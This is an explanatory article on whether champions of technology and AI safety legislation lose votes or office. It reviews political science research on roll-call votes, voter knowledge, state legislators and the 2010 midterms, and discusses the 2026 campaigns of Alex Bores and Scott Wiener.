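# Do politicians who champion technology safety regulation pay an electoral price?

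## What an electoral price is and how it is measured

Politicians who champion safety rules for a new technology take a political risk, because some voters may dislike the rules and the regulated companies can spend heavily on elections. Political scientists have studied such risks for decades, mostly by following members of the United States Congress who cast an unpopular vote and then ran for re-election. Their methods also apply, though less well, to the state legislators who have written artificial intelligence (AI) safety laws.

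For example, a state legislator writes a law requiring the largest AI developers to disclose their safety measures, and an industry group promises to spend millions of dollars to end that legislator's career. The legislator runs for Congress anyway, as Alex Bores of New York did in 2026, and loses. Whether the law caused the loss depends on how the same race would have gone if the legislator had not tried to regulate AI, which nobody can observe.

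The electoral price of a position means the votes, seat, nomination or higher office that a politician loses because of it, compared with what would have happened without it. For votes, the definition is a subtraction:

price = V₀ − V₁

Here V₁ is the share of the vote that the candidate won after taking the position, and V₀ is the share that the candidate would have won in the same election without taking it. Election officials count V₁, but researchers have to estimate V₀ from other politicians or other years, and much of the disagreement in this literature is about that estimate. The price is negative if the position wins more votes than it loses.

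In a US primary, a party's voters choose its candidate for the general election. Midterms are the elections held halfway through a president's four-year term, for all 435 seats in the House of Representatives and about a third of the Senate. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. An incumbent is the current holder of a seat. A safe seat is one that a particular party is almost certain to win, so the real contest is usually that party's primary.

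### The forms a price can take

The mildest electoral price is a lost share of the vote. A member who would have won 60% might win 58% and keep the seat, and hardly anyone would notice. Defeat is easier to see, but different voters decide general elections and primaries. A Democrat in a safe Democratic seat has little to fear from Republicans who dislike a bill, but may have much to fear from a well-funded Democratic challenger. A politician who runs for higher office faces a different electorate again, and may have to give up the old seat to run.

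An electoral price can include money spent on defence, which the vote count can hide. If attack advertisements lower a candidate's vote share by four points and allies buy enough advertising to win those points back, the vote share is unchanged even though the allies paid for the advertising. In the Bores race, Newsday (2026) reported that Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI investors and executives, spent $7.6 million against Bores, while groups partly funded by the AI company Anthropic spent more than $10 million in support. The final tally reflects both sums, so it doesn't show the separate effect of either.

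Election results don't show which politicians decided not to run, or why. The 2026 midterms had a record number of open seats, those with no incumbent on the ballot, according to ABC News' *110 House members and 19 senators will not return to their seats* (2026). But a count of open seats doesn't distinguish members who retire after a bad private poll from those who retire for family reasons. Politicians can also keep their seats by avoiding technology safety regulation. Bores (2026), in *Alex Bores*, told readers of The Nation that the super PAC's founders wanted to "make an example" of his campaign, and that their success would have a chilling effect on every statehouse. He was a candidate making his case a week before the vote, which is a reason to give his prediction somewhat less weight. But his reasoning is sound, because if a threat works, legislators avoid the electoral price by not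 introducing bills, and a study of election results will find no effect.

### Voting for a bill and championing it

In a roll-call vote, the legislature records each member's choice by name, so every member present has to vote or conspicuously avoid voting. A champion goes further by writing the bill or leading the public push for it. Championing a bill can carry a quite different electoral price from voting for it.

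Opponents with a limited budget have reason to concentrate on a law's champion. Common Dreams reported that when Leading the Future picked Bores as its first target, it cited his sponsorship of the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law. Micah Lasher, the state legislator who beat Bores in the primary, had co-sponsored the same act, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Voters who disliked the law therefore could not punish support for it by choosing Lasher over Bores. If Bores paid an electoral price, it was for leading the effort to pass the law and for the attention and money that his role attracted.

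Championing a bill also brings benefits that an ordinary vote does not, such as press coverage, donors and a reputation for getting something done. The electoral price of authorship could therefore be higher or lower than the estimated price of a yes vote. Researchers have far better data on votes, because a contested House bill gives them hundreds of recorded choices to compare but only one or two principal authors.

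### Why the price is hard to measure

In a discussion of the 2010 midterms, Good Authority, a political science site, described the simplest approach, which is to compare the Democratic incumbents who voted for their party's controversial bills with those who did not. This comparison is unreliable because members don't vote at random. They consider their districts, and those who expect a hard reelection race are the most likely to vote no.

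Comparing the average vote shares of members who voted yes and members who voted no can be badly misleading, as a hypothetical example shows. If they voted no, 100 safe members would each win 65% of the vote and 100 members in close races would each win 52%. Voting yes lowers any member's share by 2 points. If 90 of the safe members and 20 of the others vote yes, the members who voted yes average about 60.6% on election day and those who voted no average about 53.4%. A researcher who compared these averages would conclude that voting yes gained members about 7 points, when it actually lost them 2. Comparing safe members with safe members and close with close removes the error. A similar problem arose in the argument over the 2010 election. The New Republic's *Were House Dems Smart To Vote Against The Party?* cited analyses that accounted for each district's partisanship, and these contradicted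 simpler readings of the results.

The explanation above depends on members in safe seats taking more risks because they are less likely to lose. That is plausible, but the evidence is mixed. Matsusaka (2025) compared legislators' roll-call votes on specific laws with their own constituents' votes on the same laws in state referendums, a very direct measure of district opinion. He found no reliable link between competitive elections and legislators voting as their constituents did. The evidence fitted better with the idea that districts elect people who already agree with them. Giger and co-authors (2019), who also used referendums, found that Democrats followed their voters more after a close election but Republicans did not. Whether members fear their voters or merely share their views, members who vote yes come from different kinds of district than those who vote no, so a raw comparison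 of the two groups cannot isolate the electoral price of the vote.

National swings also make an electoral price hard to measure. In November 2026 Democrats took more than three dozen Republican-held House seats, some of them in places that had once looked deep red, according to CBS News' *Democrats have now flipped over 40 House seats* (2026). Even Richard Hudson, who led the House Republicans' campaign committee, lost, according to ABC News' *Here are some of the House seats that Democrats didn't expect* (2026). In hindsight, championing any bill would look like a fatal mistake for a Republican who lost and harmless for a Democrat who won, even if the bill had no effect on either race. Primaries can be affected by national swings too. National Journal's *Measuring the anti-incumbent wave* (2026) described falling support that year for incumbents of both parties among their own parties'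 voters.

The estimated effect of one vote may also reflect a member's wider voting record. Members who back their party on one hard bill tend to back it on others, and constituents may react to the pattern. The Monkey Cage's *Which Roll Call Votes Hurt the Democrats?* (2010) noted that its estimates did not control for party loyalty, so the apparent effect of particular bills might have been the effect of loyalty in general. Majority parties in the House also influence which votes are available to study, since they bring up fewer divisive ones as an election approaches.

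The phrase "without it" in the definition is also less clear than it looks. Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist, estimated that Democratic incumbents lost 5.8 points by supporting the 2010 health care reform. In a footnote to *The effects of health care reform in 2010 and beyond*, the post that reports this estimate, Nyhan (2012) conceded that without the health care vote, opponents and the press might have attacked these members for other votes. In that case, the members would have lost some or all of those points anyway. The Journalist's Resource quotes a related caution from the underlying study, that more no votes might have killed the bill and that its failure might have discouraged the party's donors and voters. The price to one member of voting for a law that passes regardless therefore differs from the price to a party of passing it, and the estimates are more informative about the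 price to the member.

### What a good comparison holds constant

A common remedy is matching. The researcher takes each member who voted yes and looks for a member who voted no but resembles the first in every respect that affects elections, then averages the differences in vote share across the pairs. The comparison should hold constant:

- the district's partisan lean, for which researchers often use its vote for president;
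- the party and the election year, so that a national swing hits both members alike;
- the rest of the voting record, so that one vote does not absorb the effect of general loyalty or ideology;
- the opponent.

Canes-Wrone and Kistner (2022), in *Out of Step and Still in Congress?*, measured the positions of incumbents and challengers separately and got different results for each. The link between a challenger's ideology and the vote weakened steadily across election cycles. For incumbents, the link weakened, held steady or strengthened, depending on the measure. An analyst who combines the two groups will tend to report that voters have stopped holding members of Congress to account, even where the evidence on incumbents does not support that.

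A study can also control for too much. If a vote provokes $5 million of attack advertising and the advertising reduces the member's support, that loss is part of the electoral price. Comparing only members who faced equal advertising would leave it out. The same applies to a member's image. *One Vote Out of Step?* (Nyhan, McGhee and colleagues, 2012) found that constituents saw members who supported health care reform as more liberal and further from themselves, and that this perception accounted for most of the apparent penalty. A researcher who controlled for perceived ideology would wrongly conclude that the vote did very little electoral harm.

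Matching is of limited use here because champions have almost no matches. A politician's own earlier results are a poor substitute, since AI safety champions have tended to be noticed when they ran for a new office before new voters. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, won a seat in Congress in November 2026, as CBS News' *San Francisco voters elect state Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Nancy Pelosi* (2026) reported. His victory is hard to compare with Bores's defeat because, although both wrote AI laws, they ran different campaigns in different cities against different rivals.

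### From lost votes to lost seats

Suppose a researcher does pin down the penalty in votes. What it does to a career depends on how close the race was going to be. A standard way to work this out treats the result as a forecast plus a random error that follows the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

P(defeat) = Φ((50 − m + d) / σ)

- P(defeat) is the probability that the member loses.
- m is the share of the two-party vote, in percent, that the member expects without the penalty. The two-party vote counts only ballots for the Democrat and the Republican, so 50 is the line between winning and losing.
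- d is the penalty in percentage points.
- σ (sigma) is the standard deviation of the result around the forecast, meaning the typical size of an election-day surprise.
- Φ (phi) is the cumulative normal distribution. Φ(z) gives the probability that a normally distributed quantity lands below a point z standard deviations from its average.

Suppose the standard deviation of the vote share, σ, is 4 points and the penalty, d, is 2 points. For a member who expects 52% of the vote, the chance of defeat is Φ(−2/4) = Φ(−0.5), or about 31%, without the penalty and Φ(0), or 50%, with it. For a member who expects 62%, the same penalty raises the chance of defeat from Φ(−3), or about 0.1%, to Φ(−2.5), or about 0.6%.

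| Expected share of the two-party vote | Chance of defeat, no penalty | Chance of defeat, 2-point penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 69% | 84% |
| 52% | 31% | 50% |
| 57% | 4% | 11% |
| 62% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The penalty would cause an average of about 38 defeats among 200 members who each expect 52% of the vote, but only about one among 200 who each expect 62%. This is a reason to be wary of arguments that count defeats. If most champions of a policy sit in safe seats, nearly all of them will survive a real penalty, which will show only in their vote shares.

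The σ of 4 points is an assumption, and the result for safe seats is sensitive to it. With σ at 6, the 2-point penalty raises the chance of defeat from 2.3% to 4.8% for the member who expects 62%. With σ back at 4, a penalty of 5.8 points raises that member's risk to about 6%. A vote on a bill can also become riskier after the member casts it, because the member's expected share can fall before the next election. The Republican share of the national House vote fell by nearly 8 points between 2024 and 2026. A drop of 8 points would take the member from an expected 62% to 54%, where the 2-point penalty raises the chance of defeat from 16% to 31%.

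The formula fits a two-party general election but works poorly for a crowded primary, where a candidate can win with well under half the vote. The result there depends on the lead over the nearest rival. If 2% of voters switch from the front-runner to the second-place candidate, the lead shrinks by 4 points, but if they switch to the fifth-place candidate, it shrinks by 2.

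## How voters learn how a legislator voted

A legislator can lose support over a vote only if voters find out about it and hold it against that legislator. Somebody has to publicise the vote, and a constituent has to hear about it and connect it with the right politician. The constituent then has to disagree with the vote and care enough to put it ahead of other considerations, above all party. Many voters don't meet all these conditions, so legislators can vote for an unpopular law and still lose very little support.

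### Hearing about the vote

Legislatures publish their roll-call votes, but few constituents look them up. Most rely on a journalist, an opponent or the member to tell them. Members choose what to mention, and their messages have a limited audience. *Sins of omission*, a study of how members of Congress present their votes, reports that just under a fifth of US adults have ever subscribed to such messages.

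*Constituents' responses to congressional roll call voting* (Ansolabehere and Jones, 2010) used two national surveys to ask people how they would have voted on important bills and how they thought their representative had voted. Nearly everyone had a preference, and most had a belief about the representative's vote. An earlier working paper, *Constituents’ Policy Perceptions and Approval of their Members of Congress* (Ansolabehere and Jones, 2006), gives detailed figures from a late 2005 online survey of 1,200 people about three House votes that had attracted wide public debate.

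| House vote | Gave an answer | Correct, of all respondents | Correct, of those who answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on "partial-birth" abortion | 64% | 47% | 74% |
| Constitutional amendment against gay marriage | 62% | 38% | 62% |
| Imports of prescription drugs | 57% | 30% | 54% |

The people who answered the question about drug imports did barely better than chance, since guessing would be right half the time. That vote split both parties, but on the abortion ban, 218 Republicans voted yes and 4 voted no. So anyone who knew their representative was a Republican could work out how he or she voted without having heard of the vote.

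Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki, in *Congressional Representation*, later applied the same approach to 44 House votes from 2006 to 2018. On the average bill, 43% of constituents knew how their representative had voted, and about two in five weren't sure. Correct beliefs outnumbered incorrect ones by roughly two to one. People with more education, higher incomes or more interest in the news knew more, and so did the constituents of members with more extreme records. Congressional Quarterly or the Washington Post had picked these votes as the most important of the year, so constituents presumably know much less about votes on ordinary bills.

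### Guessing from party

Voters who guess a legislator's vote from party get it wrong when the legislator defies the party. *Heuristics Behaving Badly* (Dancey and Sheagley, 2013) compares what citizens in a 2006 survey believed about their senators' positions on seven high-profile votes with how the senators had voted. Politically interested citizens were the most likely to be right when a senator voted with the party. They were also the most likely to be wrong when a senator broke with it, because they knew enough to guess confidently from party.

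Researchers disagree about how much voters rely on a legislator's party to guess how the legislator voted. In their working paper, Ansolabehere and Jones found that a representative's party predicted constituents' beliefs better than the actual vote did. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki studied a longer period and found that the actual vote mattered about three times as much as party. But they controlled for how close the constituent and the member were in ideology, which probably absorbs some of what voters infer from party.

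They did find that partisans tend to assume their own party's representative agrees with them. The agreement scale runs from −1, where a constituent and a representative disagree on every bill, to 1, where they agree on every bill. Constituents who belonged to the representative's party but disagreed on every bill put their agreement at −0.06 on average, as if they agreed with about as many of the votes as they opposed. A champion whose own party's voters dislike a bill may therefore be safe from them as long as nobody corrects this impression.

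### Tracing a cost to a legislator

Voters can also react to a law's effects on them without having heard of any roll call. The political scientist R. Douglas Arnold argued in *The Logic of Congressional Action* (1990) that legislators consider whether voters could trace an unwelcome effect back to them. As Hamel (2024) explains the theory in *Traceability and Mass Policy Feedback Effects*, voters must first notice the effect, as they would a lost job or a new tax, but not a change of a few cents in the price of bread. They must then see the government as the cause and be able to connect its action to a particular politician or party. A long chain of causes makes this harder, and so does support from both parties, because it leaves voters with nobody in particular to blame.

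Hamel tested part of this theory on two American jobs programmes of the 1930s. The Works Progress Administration hired and paid workers directly, while the Public Works Administration paid private contractors, who did the hiring, so only the first programme put the government's name on the pay cheque. Raising a county's Works Progress Administration spending from the 10th percentile to the 90th increased the Democratic vote by about 1.46 percentage points. Public Works Administration spending had no discernible effect.

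This supports Arnold, although it concerns credit for benefits rather than blame for costs. Hamel also cites a contrary result, that governors who introduced a state tax credit for low-paid workers gained votes even though many recipients don't realise that such credits come from the government.

If Arnold is right, an AI safety law should provoke little spontaneous anger. A law that makes the largest developers disclose their safety measures puts its direct costs on a handful of companies. Even if they raised prices to cover some of the cost, few customers would notice, and fewer still would connect the increase with a state legislature. The law's champion would also struggle to get credit, since nobody sees an accident that the law prevented.

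Politicians may worry about traceability more than voters do. *The effect of policy traceability on legislative incentives*, a preprint reporting two survey experiments, found that political elites considered traceability when judging policies, while prospective voters were indifferent to it. These results are compatible with Arnold's theory, which is about what legislators expect. Voters can blame someone for a new tax without having an opinion about traceability.

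### Disagreeing with the vote

Constituents who correctly identify how their legislator voted may not object to the vote, or may not object for long. In three survey experiments, Hill and Huber (2019) gave people information that legislators have when they vote, such as where the parties stand. The information materially changed how people said they would vote on the same bills. A poll showing that 60% of a district opposes a bill therefore doesn't mean that 60% will still oppose it after hearing from both sides.

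The legislator's own position can change opinions too. Broockman and Butler (2017), in *The Causal Effects of Elite Position-Taking on Voter Attitudes*, worked with eight Democratic state legislators from one Midwestern state, who agreed to send constituents letters with randomly chosen content. The researchers first surveyed voters, then had the legislators write to them about issues on which they had no opinion or disagreed with the legislator. A week later, the researchers asked the same people about the issues and the legislator in a seemingly unrelated telephone survey.

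In the first experiment, one legislator's letters made constituents about 6.5 percentage points more likely to agree with the positions in them. Approval of the legislator rose among constituents who had disagreed with those positions. But the comparison group received no letter, so approval may have risen simply because people liked getting one.

The second experiment dealt with this problem. Every participant received a letter from one of seven other legislators, which gave no position, a position with hardly any argument, or a position with a full argument. The issues included the minimum wage, marijuana and driver's licences for undocumented immigrants. Letters with hardly any argument moved opinion towards the legislator's position by about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1, and letters with a full argument moved it no further. Constituents who had disagreed with the position in their letter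 rated the legislator no lower than those whose letter gave no position.

This is encouraging for a champion, but the experiment could have missed a fairly large backlash among those who learned the legislator's position. The letters raised the share of constituents who could correctly identify that position by only 11 to 14 percentage points. Broockman and Butler could rule out an average fall in approval of more than about 0.03 on the 0-to-1 scale. But if only one constituent in eight learned the position from the letter, an average fall of 0.03 could mean a fall of 0.24 among those who did. The voters also heard only from the legislator, in a friendly letter with a paragraph about the legislator's ties to the community. Broockman and Butler acknowledge that competing messages might change the results, and a champion opposed by a super PAC will face many such messages.

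In WashU's *Politicians have power to change voters’ minds, study shows* (2014), Butler predicted even larger effects for better-known officials, such as members of Congress. This is plausible for persuasion, but better-known officials also have better-funded opponents, and the experiments included no opponents.

Politicians can also soften disagreement by how they explain a vote. After a Senate vote that killed an immigration reform bill, Grose, Malhotra and Van Houweling (2015), in *Explaining Explanations*, arranged for all 100 senators to receive two letters from constituents, one in favour of reform and one against. Senators were as likely to answer critics as supporters, and as likely to tell them how they had voted. But after stating their vote, they told critics different things than they told supporters. A senator who had voted for reform would admit it to an opponent of immigration,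 then mention supporting more spending on border security.

The researchers then randomly assigned ordinary people to read examples of these replies. Readers gave more support to a senator who added positions they agreed with than to one who plainly defended the vote. Many readers of the tailored replies also misreported how the senator had voted, although they had just read this in the reply.

A champion can use the same technique, for instance by telling a business owner about a vote to reduce bureaucracy elsewhere. It probably works less well for the author of a bill. A single yes vote is a small part of a senator's record and can be presented alongside other votes, but someone who has spent a year as the public face of a law will find it harder to leave readers unsure where they stand. Neither study tested this, since the letters in both explained positions and votes, not authorship.

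### When a vote outweighs party

Even if voters know about a vote and dislike it, they may care more about party. Measuring how much a vote matters is hard because people who like their representative tend to assume that they agree on the issues, so surveys will show agreement and approval going together even if agreement has no effect. Ansolabehere and Jones dealt with this by using the representative's actual vote as an instrumental variable, since a constituent's fondness for a representative can change what the constituent believes about a vote but not the vote itself. They found that the part of people's beliefs that the actual vote could account for did predict approval. The method assumes that the actual vote affects approval only through those beliefs and has no other connection with approval, which nobody can fully check.

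Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki backed up this method with two experiments. In 2009 they told randomly chosen members of a sample of 5,700 how their representatives had voted on two bills. In 2018 they told 2,000 people randomly invented votes for their representatives, then gave them the true votes afterwards. In both years, being told that the representative had voted with or against them moved people's approval by 9 or 10 percentage points. In 2009, approval moved by a similar amount when people were told the representative's party.

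Effects this large on individuals are compatible with small effects on elections, because constituents disagree with one another. Ansolabehere and Kuriwaki estimate that agreement on an issue is worth about 20 points among the people concerned. Opinion in a typical district splits 60–40 on a bill. A member who sides with the majority gains among the 60% and loses among the 40%:

0.60 × 20 − 0.40 × 20 = 4

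That is 4 points of margin over the opponent, or about 2 points of vote share. Even this may be too high for a single bill, because the measure averages agreement over all the votes a survey asked about.

The calculation also assumes that both sides care equally. A more general version is:

d = 100 × k × (o × a − s × b)

- d is again the penalty in points of vote share.
- k is the share of voters who know about the vote and who cast it.
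- o and s are the shares of those voters who oppose and support the vote.
- a is the fraction of these opponents whose votes the member loses, and b is the fraction of these supporters whose votes the member gains.

Suppose that 40% of voters know about a vote, that they oppose it by 55% to 45%, and that it changes which candidate one in five people on each side choose. The penalty is 0.8 points, and an advertising campaign that doubled the share who knew about the vote would raise the penalty to 1.6 points. Now suppose that 40% again know about the vote and 70% of them support it, but the member gains only one in twenty of these supporters and loses two-fifths of the opponents. The penalty is then 3.4 points.

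Studies of single bills often find no effect. Highton's *Do roll call votes influence member reelection prospects?* linked a survey of more than 30,000 people to their House members' positions on five prominent proposals from Barack Obama's first term. Only the vote on health care reform clearly affected whether people supported their incumbent. The four without a clear effect included the Dodd-Frank law on financial regulation, which is perhaps the closest of the five to an AI safety law because it restrained a powerful industry to prevent rare disasters.

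### Opinions that voters do not yet hold

Arnold also argues that legislators cannot safely rely on voters' ignorance. They have to consider what he called potential preferences, the opinions that inattentive citizens would form if someone drew their attention to an issue. A member who wants to be re-elected has to guess how many such citizens there are, which way they would lean, and how likely it is that anyone will rouse them. In Arnold's account, citizens are more likely to be roused when a law's effects are large, come soon after it passes and fall on people who live near one another, and when someone articulate, whom he calls an instigator, complains in public. His theory can therefore explain why members worry about votes that no constituent has ever mentioned to them.

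The 2009 experiment provides some evidence that this worry is reasonable. Information about a legislator's votes changed approval among people who had no belief about those votes or were wrong about some of them, but it had almost no effect on people who already had the facts right. An opponent can therefore most easily move voters who don't yet know how the legislator voted, and a survey taken before the campaign would not show the threat they pose.

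On the other hand, Ansolabehere and Jones estimated in their working paper that if everyone knew their representative's name, party and votes on the three bills, opinions of representatives would change only slightly, because good and bad news would largely cancel out. But an opponent doesn't have to tell voters everything, and will pick the vote the district is most likely to dislike.

### State legislators and the authors of bills

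The surveys of what voters know about roll-call votes all concern Congress, but most AI safety laws are state laws, and voters know far less about state legislators than about members of Congress. Rogers (2023), in *What Americans Know About Statehouse Democracy*, surveyed about 1,000 Americans in autumn 2018. In the weeks before the election, only 9% could name their representative in the lower house of their state legislature, and another 11% named their member of the US House instead. Recalling a name is harder than recognising one on a ballot, and in a separate Tennessee survey 26% of voters could pick out their state legislator from a list of five names. Asked whether their state required background checks for all gun sales, 46% answered correctly, slightly worse than guessing.

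Voters have few ways to find out more. Rogers (2023) notes in *Accountability in State Legislatures* that the number of reporters covering state government has fallen by a third since the turn of the century. He estimates that coverage would have to roughly triple before voters knew as much about their state legislature as they do about Congress. When he asked voters whether they could remember anything their state representative had done for the district, 60% said no and another 18% didn't know.

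Voters who don't know how their legislator voted rely on party and national politics instead. Their opinions of the president predict their choices in state legislative elections better than their opinions of the legislature do. Incumbents also have few rivals who might publicise a vote. More than a third regularly face no challenger in either the primary or the general election, and fewer than 15% face one from their own party. Consistent with this, Rogers found little sign of voters punishing state legislators for individual votes. Legislators seem to know that voters have trouble tracing policies to them. Rogers told WFYI (2023), an Indiana public broadcaster, that only 15% of legislators thought voters knew whom to blame for policies they disliked.

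An ordinary yes vote on a state AI safety bill is therefore almost invisible to voters. Writing the bill is more visible, mainly because an opponent can simply tell voters that the candidate wrote the law, without explaining a roll call or a committee amendment. Champions also publicize their role when they give interviews and campaign on what they have passed, and they lose the cover that a large majority gives legislators who only voted yes.

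A champion of regulation is even more exposed when running for Congress. Most voters in the new district will have no opinion of the candidate, so the first to advertise can give them one. In a primary, voters also can't use party to choose between candidates. A New Yorker who had never heard of Alex Bores could have learned everything about him from the advertising in his race, much of it paid for by people with a direct interest in how states regulate AI.

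## What unpopular votes have cost members of Congress

Members of the House of Representatives often vote against the wishes of their districts and keep their seats. *Incongruent Voting or Symbolic Representation?* (Cayton and Dawkins, 2021) compared high-profile House votes from 2008 to 2014 with opinion in each member's district. Members opposed the local majority on one vote in three. Republicans opposed it much more often than Democrats, but voters don't appear to have punished them at a higher rate.

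If members cast unpopular votes this often, most of those votes must do them little harm at the polls, though a few may still do a lot. Some researchers have compared members' whole voting records with election results over several decades. Others have tried to isolate the effect of single votes, especially those Democrats cast before the 2010 midterms. Oddly, the estimated harm from one vote on health care reform is larger than the usual estimates for a whole record that is out of step with constituents.

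### Whole voting records

A member is out of step if their voting record is further from the district's opinion than the records of other members with similar districts. *Out of Step, Out of Office* (Canes-Wrone, Brady and Cogan, 2002) used House elections from 1956 to 1996 to test whether such members do worse. It compared incumbents by how strongly they had supported their party in roll-call votes. This is a reasonable measure because a Democrat who votes with the party more than other Democrats from similar districts is usually to the left of the district. The controls included the district's ideology, the quality of the challenger and campaign spending.

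In every election, incumbents who had supported their party more won a smaller share of the vote. The effect was about as large as other well-known influences on House elections. *Ideological extremists in the U.S. Congress* (Bonica and Cox, 2017) summarises the estimate as a loss of 1 to 3 percentage points for a Democrat who moves one standard deviation to the left, which is a large move for a sitting member. Strong supporters of their party were also more likely to lose their seats.

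The true penalty may be somewhat larger, because a voting record that is out of step with constituents can attract strong challengers and heavy campaign spending.

These results concern patterns of voting across hundreds of roll calls. One vote barely changes such a pattern, so on this evidence alone a member could expect to lose almost no support over a single unpopular vote.

### Partisan voting and the penalty

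American voting has become much more partisan since the period that Canes-Wrone, Brady and Cogan studied. Bonica and Cox found that the correlation between a district's vote for Congress and its vote for president in contested races rose from 0.34 in 1980 to 0.86 in 2012 (0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one). If people vote for a party regardless of what its local candidate has done, the candidate's record should matter less.

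Bonica and Cox trace the change to the fight for control of the House. Before 1994 the Republicans had been in the minority for forty years, and they needed a national swing of about 8 points to win a majority, while the vote typically varied by only about 3. After their victory that year, either party could hope to win the next election, and one more seat might decide who ran the House. Each party therefore had more reason to spend money tying the other's candidates to unpopular national leaders.

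In one example, Republicans would win 55% of a district's vote if everyone voted based on party, but only 45% if everyone voted based on the candidates, perhaps because the local Democrat has broken with the party on issues that matter there. The Republicans will try to make the race about the national parties, while the Democrat will try to keep it local.

Their model divides the voters in a district into those who choose between candidates and those who choose between parties:

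V = α × Φ(P − μ) + (1 − α) × Φ(C − μ)

- V is the Democrat's share of the two-party vote.
- α is the fraction of voters who choose between parties.
- P is the midpoint between the two parties' average positions on a left–right scale.
- C is the midpoint between the two local candidates' positions.
- μ is the position of the district's average voter.
- Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution, because the model assumes that voters' positions follow a bell curve.

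Voters who choose between candidates pick the one whose position is closer to their own, so everyone to the left of the midpoint between the two candidates votes for the Democrat. If the Democrat moves left and the Republican stays put, the midpoint moves left too, and the voters between the old midpoint and the new one switch to the Republican. Voters who choose between parties compare their own position with where the parties stand, and one candidate's move has almost no effect on that.

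Bonica and Cox fitted the model to 3,957 House and Senate contests from 1980 to 2012, and estimated candidates' positions from the people who donated to them. A Democrat who moved one standard deviation to the left lost about 4.5 points among voters who choose between candidates. The median share of such voters fell from roughly 75% before 1994 to roughly 25% afterwards. Multiplying the two figures gives the approximate loss across the whole electorate:

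before 1994: 0.75 × 4.5 ≈ 3.4 points

after 1994: 0.25 × 4.5 ≈ 1.1 points

Bonica and Cox inferred the shares of these two kinds of voter from how well each contest's result fitted each pattern, without observing the voters directly. They tried placing the break in every election year from 1988 to 2000, and 1994 fitted best. They found a similar break when they used positions based on roll-call votes instead of donations.

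Canes-Wrone and Kistner dispute the timing. When they treated incumbents and challengers alike, as Bonica and Cox had, they found a gradual decline since 1980 and no sudden drop in 1994. Their separate results for incumbents varied with the measure, but they matter more here because candidates with a congressional voting record to defend are normally incumbents. The safest reading is that incumbents still lose votes over their records, probably a point or two for a large departure from the district.

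If Bonica and Cox are right, partisan voting makes members share the blame for whatever their party does. They estimate that a whole party that moved one standard deviation towards its extreme would lose about 7 points among voters who choose between parties. A member who voted against the party's unpopular bill would lose votes along with the rest of the party, and so has less reason to vote against it.

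This reasoning applies to general elections. In a primary, where party labels are no guide, a candidate's record may count for more.

### State legislators

Rogers (2017), in *Electoral Accountability for State Legislative Roll Calls and Ideological Representation*, tested how state legislators' overall voting records and single votes affected their elections. State legislators faced a smaller electoral penalty than members of Congress for being out of step with their districts, especially where the news media covered them little or one party dominated the district.

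To study single votes, Rogers used referendums on 30 bills that legislators had also voted on, including bills on collective bargaining and gay marriage. Voters appeared to punish legislators for unpopular votes on 4 of the 30.

Some of the 4 effects may be due to chance, since 30 tests at the usual 5% significance threshold would produce one or two apparent effects even if no bill had any. The bills were also unusually controversial, since most bills never go to a referendum. The rate for ordinary state legislation is therefore probably lower than 4 in 30, although a null result in a single state can also mean that there were too few data to detect a small penalty.

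### The four votes before the 2010 midterms

In November 2010 the Democrats lost 63 House seats, well above the median academic forecast of 44 or 45. Much of the argument that followed concerned four bills. The bank rescue of October 2008, known as TARP, let the Treasury spend up to $700 billion to prop up the financial system. The stimulus of early 2009 cut taxes and increased public spending during the recession. Cap-and-trade, which the House passed in June 2009, would have limited greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. Health care reform, later called the Affordable Care Act or Obamacare, passed in March 2010 with no Republican votes.

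On raw averages, Democrats who had supported these bills did better than Democrats who had not, because Democrats who opposed them tended to come from more conservative districts. In an analysis on Good Authority, written the day after the election, the political scientist Eric McGhee counted how many of the four bills each Democratic incumbent had supported and adjusted for campaign money and each district's 2008 votes for president and the House. After these adjustments, each yes vote lost the incumbent about two-thirds of a point in the average Democratic incumbent's district, where Barack Obama had won 63% of the vote, and about 4 points in the most Republican districts that Democrats held.

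Counting the bills assumes that each one hurt members equally at the polls. Within a week, McGhee and his colleague John Sides had published separate estimates for each bill on The Monkey Cage. Seth Masket and Steven Greene ran their own comparison, which Masket described in *The most damaging roll call vote* (Enik Rising, 2010). They looked only at the 41 Democrats running for re-election in the party's 50 most conservative districts, and they accounted for each district's partisanship and each member's overall voting record. The table sets these estimates beside two later ones.

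| Analysis | Who was compared | Health care | Stimulus | Cap-and-trade | Bank rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Monkey Cage | Democratic incumbents with an opponent | 4.5 points lost | 2.8 points lost | 2.1 points lost | No clear effect |
| Enik Rising | 41 Democrats in conservative districts | 5.2 points lost | No clear effect | No clear effect | Not tested |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Similar Democrats matched with each other | 5.8 points lost | – | – | – |
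| Highton | Over 30,000 survey respondents | About 10 points lost among the law's opponents | Not tested | No clear effect | Not tested |

The estimates for health care reform agree well. Highton's looks much larger than the others because it covers only voters who opposed the law. He found that they were about 10 percentage points less likely to re-elect a member who had voted for it. If half of a district opposed the law, and supporters were no more likely to re-elect the member because of that vote, the member would lose about 5 points overall.

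For the cap-and-trade vote, McGhee and Sides found a modest average electoral penalty, but neither Masket and Greene nor Highton found a clear one. Masket and Greene's sample of 41 members was too small to detect a 2-point penalty reliably, so their result doesn't rule one out. Highton's sample was far larger, but he tested something narrower, whether voters' own opinions of a bill affected how they responded to their member's vote on it. A voter who had no opinion on emissions permits, but who decided from the advertising that the local Democrat was too liberal, would add to the penalty McGhee and Sides measured but might not affect Highton's result.

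If the cap-and-trade penalty is real, voters punished members for the position they took. The bill never became law, so it can't have raised anyone's energy costs. Most of the health care law had also not taken effect by November 2010. A vote for a law can therefore become a liability before voters have felt the law's effects or traced them to anyone.

### How one vote changed a member's image

McGhee, Sides, Masket and Greene then joined Brendan Nyhan to write *One Vote Out of Step?*, the fullest study of the episode. It confirmed that health care reform was the vote that mattered. Its comparison of closely matched members produced the 5.8-point estimate, while The Journalist's Resource gives an average loss of 4.5 points from the same study. The estimates may differ because Democrats who voted no mostly represented conservative districts, so most of the matched pairs came from places where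 a yes vote was likely to hurt more.

The study also used a survey of more than 28,000 voters in about 230 districts where a Democratic incumbent faced a Republican. Respondents placed their own representative on a scale from liberal to conservative. They rated members who supported the reform as more liberal, even after the researchers accounted for the rest of the members' voting records. The difference was clearest among independent and Republican respondents.

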